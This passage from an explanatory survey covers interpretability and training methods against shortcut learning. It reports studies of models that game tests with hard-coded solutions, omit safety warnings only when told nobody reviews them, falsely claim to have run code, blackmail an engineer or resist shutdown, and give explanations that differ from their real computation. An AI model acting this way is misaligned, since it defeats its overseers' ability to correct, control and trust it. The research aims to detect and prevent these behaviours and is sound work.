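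Mallen and colleagues also tried probes that don't need labels for most of their training. One method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. These probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, but they were less accurate, recovering 54% of the gap on the hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones and 15% when trained on all the data.

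These models may be easier to interpret than most. They still had to answer correctly for Alice, so the right answer remained useful even when they processed Bob's prompts. Keeping the right answers available is less useful in a model trained only on wrong ones. Consistent with this, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' truth probe was worse at separating the truth from the kind of error they had trained the model to make.

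Mallen and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't require guessing the unintended route. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of scores was on new questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. The AUC was lower, between 0.69 and 0.90, on three datasets where the models behaved much the same under both names, so the detector was responding to more than the name. This kind of detector can show that something in the computation has changed, but people still have to investigate what changed.

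Later work has tested other kinds of hidden knowledge and other methods of reading it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by prompting and by reading the model's internal state. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, and contrasts this with methods that train a separate decoder to interpret activations. A persona or decoder that writes sentences can convey more than the single score from a linear probe, but it can also make up a plausible report, which a linear probe is too simple to do.

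### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the effect. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The researchers suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated the features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This suggests that it uses the state to find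 the capital, because swapping the state features should not change the answer to "Sacramento" if the model had only linked Dallas to Austin.

This establishes that the Texas step affects the answer to this prompt, but not that it is the whole route. Lindsey and colleagues found that a direct association from Dallas to Austin was also active. Their method relies on a simplified copy of the model, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

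Small samples also cause errors. Researchers often claim that a set of components is enough to carry the answer, meaning that patching those components changes the output in, say, 90% of cases. He and colleagues tested claims of this kind that were false by a narrow margin. When they used estimates from 100 prompts, they accepted the false claims 38% of the time.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

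*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) describes two algorithms for modular addition that always give the same answer but compute it differently. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit $p$, as hours do on a clock. The researchers trained small networks on this task with $p = 59$.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. For example, on a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.

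The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The two algorithms give each possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

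Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score doesn't depend on $c$, so it changes how far the correct answer scores above the others but not which answer scores highest. The factor is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite, like 1 and 7, because the halfway point is then the centre of the circle and has no direction. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with only one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%.

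Researchers can also use the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a network without ordinary attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer hardly depended on the distance between the two numbers, as the Clock algorithm predicts. Both networks got every sum right, so their answers alone would not have revealed the difference.

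Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and trained hundreds more. They studied groups of neurons together rather than single neurons. The supposed Clock networks had the same disc-shaped internal geometry as the Pizza networks, and their neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. The researchers conclude that both kinds use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in this setting. A third architecture, which receives the two numbers side by side, had a different geometry, though the researchers place it in the same broad family.

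Part of the disagreement is about how finely to describe a computation. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treated Clock and Pizza as two low-level versions of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized language models do ordinary addition with a version of the Clock. The Clock and Pizza formulas are enough to prove that identical answers can come from different computations, but it is less certain that Zhong and colleagues' trained networks are an example.

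Even with complete access to a network, researchers may find more than one description that fits it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) compared a small network that computes "one or the other but not both" with 56 logical formulas for that function, and four of them matched the network's internal workings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that performed the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. He et al. compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seeds. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while another run needed five. The accuracies were 99% and 97%, respectively.

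Much of this ambiguity is harmless, but where two descriptions predict different outputs for some inputs, those inputs make good test cases.

### Abilities that return quickly

Further training can reveal what an earlier round of fine-tuning left in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers on tasks that included counting how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could either count the b's directly or count the a's and add one.

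Models that had almost never counted b's in pretraining took the second route. They did well on new strings only when the coincidence held. Removing 5 to 15 neurons made them count a's again, and probes could still read the number of a's from their activations. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper", because it was a thin layer over an ability that was still there. Models that had counted b's more often in pretraining learned to count them properly when the coincidence had some exceptions.

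The old abilities also came back quickly with training. In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write short stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen stories with twists. The researchers then trained both models to write them:

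| Training steps | Model that had unlearned twists | Model that had never seen them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The second model is needed for comparison because almost any model will eventually learn to write twists. Only the difference in speed suggests that the first model still had the ability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also be a shallow change, affecting mainly the opening words of its replies. But fine-tuning can go deeper. In the counting experiments, higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation, particularly when the fine-tuning data lacked the coincidence.

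Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use differences in learning speed to test for tendencies that a model shows only in rare circumstances. They fine-tune the model briefly on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the tendency should need fewer parameters to start showing it everywhere. This expectation agrees with the earlier calculation for networks with more than one layer, in which a pathway that already carries a signal receives more of the gradient.

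To test whether limited fine-tuning can reveal hidden misbehaviour, researchers built five models that each misbehaved in one way, such as leaving out safety warnings, but only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review the responses. Limited fine-tuning could distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, while ten prompting techniques that didn't use this trigger could not. For most behaviours, the difference after fine-tuning was greatest when the researchers updated 3% to 10% of the parameters.

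Kane and colleagues also tested a tendency that nobody had planted. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any, but ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. The researchers trained it separately on false claims of running code, angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs. When they updated only 5% of the parameters, false claims of running code reached 64% of their level under full training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. When they updated all the parameters, the model learned all three behaviours and the difference disappeared.

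The auditor can use the method without knowing what triggers a behaviour. Examples on a related topic were enough to expose seven other models with planted tendencies. But the auditor must already suspect the behaviour, and the method doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false alarms or misses a hidden tendency. The comparison with a control model matters because some behaviours are harder to learn than others for reasons unrelated to any hidden tendency. All five of their models were slow to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so in secret.

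### Asking the model

A language model can describe how it reached an answer, but it may have learned to describe a method without using it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The model's internal features showed a different method for adding 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95. The same features were active when the model only answered the question and when it also explained its answer.

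The features for the last digits also appeared in text unrelated to arithmetic exercises. When the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count years since 1959, it again combined a 6 and a 9 to get the final 5 in 1995. Replacing the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This intervention is better evidence of the model's method than the model's own description of it.

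Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately, because training rewarded correct predictions regardless of how the model made them. This account doesn't involve any attempt to deceive. The explanation is another output, and a model can learn to produce it by a different route from the one it uses to do the task.

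The steps a model writes before its answer can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a hard calculation where the user gave Claude a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing steps that would lead to it. Checking such cases is slow, because people needed a few hours to understand the internal steps even for prompts of a few dozen words.

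Training a model to explain itself better doesn't guarantee accurate explanations, because the model can learn to write what its trainers expect instead of basing its explanations on its own computation. Self-descriptions may still contain some information about that computation. *Split Personality Training* cites studies in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. A model's description can also suggest a route that researchers hadn't considered, which they can then check with new test cases or by patching.

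## Ways to make training teach the intended route

Trainers can try to block an unintended route by changing the examples, their prompts, or the model's internal state during training, or by adding explanations to the targets. Nearly all of these methods require some idea of what the unintended route is.

### Examples that break the coincidence

The simplest remedy is to add training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This worked for BERT on the HANS test cases. Knowledge-aligned SFT and process supervision instead rewrite or replace the training targets.

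If a dataset already contains a few exceptions to the shortcut, a trainer can give them more weight. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pictures show a bird in its usual habitat and 50 do not. A classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. If each exception counts 19 times, the two groups have equal weight and that classifier's weighted accuracy is only 50%.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adjust the weights as training proceeds. They divide the data into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

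$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{group } g].$$

Without further changes, this method failed on large networks. A large network can memorise the 50 exceptions, and once their loss is close to zero, multiplying it by 19 makes no difference. Stronger weight decay or early stopping limits memorisation, and with either one, the method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language inference task.

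*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes a method that takes less compute. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that classifies birds by the background often represents the bird as well. They therefore retrain only the last layer, on a small dataset in which the background doesn't predict the bird. The two-weight model shows why this can work. If the strong cue is right in only half of the new examples, the margin is $w_2 + 3w_1$ in one half and $w_2 - 3w_1$ in the other. The average loss is lowest at $w_1 = 0$, whatever the value of $w_2$, so retraining removes the model's reliance on the strong cue and doesn't need to build new features.

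On standard tests, last-layer retraining matched or beat more elaborate methods with far less computation, but it can't recover a cue that the earlier layers never learned to extract. Both methods also require trainers to know the shortcut well enough to find or create examples where it fails.

Adding good examples can hide a problem if they leave the coincidence in place. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes ruled out "always do harm" but not "do harm when fish are involved". Harmless fish recipes would have ruled out the second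 rule too.

The same thing happened with a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. GPT-4o's answers were misaligned 22.3% of the time when a system prompt required answers as a Python string, and less than 0.4% of the time without that prompt. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless chats worked better, with a misalignment rate of 0.41% under the Python prompt.

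### Requesting the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training targets but adds a request for the flaw to the training prompts. The trainer leaves the request out when using the model. Wichers and colleagues developed the method independently of Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), and both groups' papers are called *Inoculation Prompting*.

The loss gives one reason to expect that requesting the flaw in the training prompt will work. Training pushes up the logit of each target token, which is the model's score for that token, with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Suppose a flawed target token has a probability of 0.02 under a plain prompt and 0.6 under a prompt that requests the flaw. The request reduces the push from 0.98 to 0.4. It also reduces how far the log-odds have to rise to reach a probability of 0.95, from 6.8 to 2.5. Parts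 of the target that the request doesn't make more likely, such as correct Python syntax, are still pushed up as strongly as under the plain prompt.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on short programming problems. Each prompt described a problem and gave one test case, and each target was a function that simply returned the value the test required. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, which had only been pretrained, and then gave it new problems without the request. They counted a solution as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed the others.

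Wichers and colleagues found that models trained with requests such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than models trained without them. When every training target was a hack, two of the four requests still produced a better model than the original. They suggest that the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. When half the targets were correct solutions, all four requests produced a better model than the original.

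Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, helped much less, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Training normally and adding a safety instruction at test time also worked less well than every inoculation prompt. With Mixtral, which could already follow instructions, inoculation raised the rate of correct solutions only slightly above the original model's.

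None of the requests made the original Qwen model hack, which doesn't fit the calculation with 0.02 and 0.6. The model probably had not yet learned to follow instructions. If the requests worked by making hacks more likely, they could have done so only after training began.

In another experiment, all the targets were correct, as they were in the experiment with stars and moons. Llama 3 8B learned to rate how favourable restaurant reviews were on a scale from 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned, such as food or service. The researchers filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this pattern in the test, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

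Here the inoculation prompt described the coincidence: "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". Over at least ten runs, models trained with this kind of prompt were much more accurate on the reversed test than the original model or models trained without it. The best of six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the coincidence. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance helped much less. The method also worked in a second version of the experiment, where food was the misleading topic and the prompts did not list the topics.

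The model can use the description to narrow the score to either 0–2 or 3–4, but it has to read the review to choose the exact score. This may be why it learned to judge the reviews and rely less on ambiance.

### Choosing the request

Wichers and colleagues expected the best inoculation prompts to be those that most strongly elicit the flaw from the original model. A trainer can measure this without any fine-tuning. They compared it with each prompt's success as an inoculation:

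| Flaw in the training data | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded solutions | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreement with the user about divisors | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Hostile replies to Reddit posts | Qwen-2-7B | 0.69 |
| Scores that depend on ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |

A simple theory predicts this relationship. Let $T^*$ be the level of the flaw in the targets and $T_s$ the level the original model shows when the prompt requests it. Training under the request changes the flaw by $T^* - T_s$ when the request is present, and some fraction $k$ of that change carries over to plain prompts:

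$$\text{change under a plain prompt} = k\,(T^* - T_s).$$

Suppose the original model shows the flaw at 5 out of 100 under a plain prompt and 60 under the request, and the targets show it at 100. With $k = 1$, inoculated training raises the flaw under a plain prompt to 45 instead of 100. A request that elicited the full 100 from the original model would prevent any rise.

If a request for the unwanted behaviour also elicits the desired behaviour, the model will not learn the desired behaviour either. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief responses with a prompt that requested brevity, the model learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the responses were playful and empathetic and the prompt requested playfulness, the model learned neither trait, because playful responses tend to be empathetic too.

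The prompt's wording can matter a lot, as it did for the divisor problems, in which the user was always right. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that requested praise reduced the amount of praise but mostly left the agreement unchanged or increased it. Three prompts elicited a lot of agreement from the original model but did little to inoculate it, which partly explains the modest correlation.

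Tan and colleagues showed that when training prompts request one of two habits that always occur together, the model tends to learn the other. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they included a request for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Tan and colleagues also found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code.

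Tan and colleagues tested whether the request works through what the model already associates with it. They first taught a Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct request did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the evidence for this mechanism is mixed.

### When the flaw comes back

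After inoculation, a model can still show a flaw when prompts resemble the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual formatting as the training data. They then trained ten models with the request "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of these gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time. Restoring the request brought the rate close to 100% in the models where inoculation had worked. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also often brought the name back.

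Training a model on its own responses reduced this problem in one experiment with false trivia answers. When Dubiński and colleagues restored the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had been trained on its own responses and about 22% if it had been trained on another model's. Similar but harmless prompts no longer caused misalignment in the GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

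Later methods have had similar problems. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training that uses an invented token to mark the contexts where misbehaviour belongs. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, every system prompt containing the token increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the request often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, in which researchers restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to respond as it does without the prompt.

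A flaw that appears only under unusual prompts may still be better than one that appears everywhere. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic's production reinforcement learning that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. But a developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts can easily miss the remaining flaw.

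Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting may come from changing the prompt, regardless of what the new prompt means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, re-ran seven set-ups based on the two original papers. In some of them, irrelevant prompts, such as one about a chess player, also weakened the learned behaviour, because the model tied it to the prompt. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the desired behaviour along with the flaw. Using thousands of rephrasings restored much of the desired behaviour but usually also brought back some of the flaw.

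Riché and Warncke also struggled to reproduce the result with hard-coded solutions. They point out that one of the requests describes exactly what every target does. A model that can follow such a request has almost nothing left to learn, so the absence of hacking afterwards may only mean that training had little effect. This objection is weaker for the restaurant reviews, where the description of the coincidence did not determine the score. The original papers also found that irrelevant prompts did much worse than relevant ones. A prompt's meaning therefore seems to matter, but the size of its effect varies between set-ups, and Riché and Warncke used only one training run for each result.

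A later paper, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, questions whether reduced agreement was the right measure of success on the divisor problems. It uses a rebuilt version of the task that makes shortcuts harder to learn. Across 16 prompts, two positions for the prompt and four training runs for each, inoculation reduced agreement with wrong answers by as much as 55.3 percentage points. But it did not teach the models the intended route, since they correctly rejected and replaced the user's answer less than 0.6% of the time in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

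### Writing under one prompt and training under another

In the perfect-labels experiment, a model wrote honest programs under a prompt urging it to hack, then learned to hack when it was trained on those programs without the prompt. Recontextualisation, which Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and others developed, reverses this mismatch. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on them under a prompt that permits or requests misbehaviour.

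Both effects follow from the fact that a model's own unfiltered samples give no average direction to training. Let $q(y)$ be the frequency of response $y$ in the training data and $x'$ the prompt used in training. Then

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x') = \sum_y \big[q(y) - p(y \mid x')\big]\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x').$$

Training strengthens whatever is more common in the data than in the responses the model would write under the training prompt. In the invented counts for the perfect-labels experiment, 32% of the traces in the data stated an intention to pass the tests, compared with 5% under the plain prompt. Because of this 27-point difference, training pushed the model towards stating that intention. Suppose instead that the model states the intention in 2% of traces under a prompt that discourages hacking and in 43% under a prompt that encourages hacking. If the model writes the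 data under the first prompt and is trained on it under the second, the difference is −41 points, and training pushes the model away from stating the intention.

The researchers tested this on tasks with checks that were easy to game, such as counting keywords. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 responses to each task, then fine-tuned it on the one that scored highest. Gaming increased when they used the same prompt for writing and training, even if that prompt discouraged it. When the training prompt was more permissive of gaming than the writing prompt, gaming fell below its original level. A training prompt that made a general request to exploit the evaluation worked better than one that described the particular cheat, so a trainer may need only a rough idea of what could go wrong.

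Recontextualisation can make a model slightly worse at following instructions, because it trains the model on good responses to prompts that requested bad ones. The method may also be unnecessary when the training signal is already good. In a reinforcement learning test with a strong lie detector, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualisation reduced it to 6.0%.

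### Changing the model's internal state

A trainer can also act on the model's activations. In preventative steering, the trainer adds a vector that represents the flaw to the model's internal state $h$ during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This works like an inoculation prompt: since the vector already makes the flawed output likely, the weights have less to learn. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does the opposite and removes the flaw's directions from the model's state while it trains. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the unwanted concept, the two methods replace $h$ with

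$$\text{steering: } h + \alpha v, \qquad \text{ablation: } h - VV^\top h.$$

With those directions ablated, training can't lower the loss by making more use of them, so it has to fit the targets another way. Gradient routing instead controls where in the network learning takes place. The trainer blocks the gradients from chosen examples everywhere except in one part of the network, so that the model learns the unwanted behaviour there. The trainer can then remove that part.

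Riché and colleagues compared steering and ablation with their own method, the inoculation adapter. They first train an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone. They freeze this adapter and keep it attached while training a second adapter on the task, then discard the first and keep the second. In one set-up, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

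They tested the methods on nine such pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviour, with models from five families. On average, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting or steering did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of the wanted behaviour. CAFT did worse on average than the best alternatives, as did a penalty that keeps the model close to its original outputs on neutral text, an idea similar to self-distillation. The results varied so much between set-ups that the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain.

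Adapters have a clearer advantage when no prompt can elicit the unwanted behaviour. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher, hoping it would learn to answer in French but not in the cipher. The original model could not use the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher. With all three kinds of adapter, the model answered in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training included no unenciphered French. With the basic adapter, far fewer prompts unexpectedly brought back the unwanted behaviour.

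These methods still need a good representation of the flaw, or data that demonstrates it. They can also remove too much. Nadaf's intervention, for example, blocked the narrow task along with the misalignment.

### Training on reasons

Training targets can also include an explanation of why an output is right. Two rules may lead to the same action for different reasons, in which case the explanation can distinguish between them.

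In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could achieve a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then had the model write new responses under a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant avoided the unethical option in these transcripts too, but it discussed its values and obligations more. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Removing the prompt had taught GPT-4o-mini to think about hacking, but here it taught the model to reason better about ethics. The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning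 trace, so the discussion of values and obligations was part of the visible response.

A smaller dataset used less similar examples, in which users faced the ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples gave a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, the same as about 85 million tokens of the original kind of scenario. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to agree better with Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasons given in the responses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

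de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a smaller but more controlled test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then measured how often it boxed its answers to other kinds of question. After training on the solutions alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training response began with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. The sentence rules out the narrower rule "box the answers to mathematics questions". A model that has just written the sentence also tends to act consistently with it.

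But an irrelevant sentence, describing the question as one of a larger set of problems, raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%. The content of the reason evidently matters, but some of the improvement came from something else.

Including reasons in training responses can strengthen bad behaviour as well as good. In another of their experiments, a model resisted shutdown more strongly when its training responses explained why its continued operation mattered. A small Qwen model showed the trained behaviour more strongly after training on explanations written by GPT-4.1 than on explanations it wrote itself, but the GPT-4.1 explanations also reduced its accuracy on difficult science questions more.

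Anthropic already uses reasons in its own training. The January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude explains why the model should act in certain ways, where an earlier version listed principles. Evidence for the effect of giving reasons has to come from experiments. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

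Later training can undo these gains. De la Fuente and Conmy studied two Qwen3-32B models that other researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy. That training had made both models less likely to misbehave in scenarios like Anthropic's. One had learned only from example responses, while the other had first trained on documents about the philosophy. After further training on harmless, unrelated examples, the model that had learned only from responses lost up to 88% of its improvement, and the other lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.
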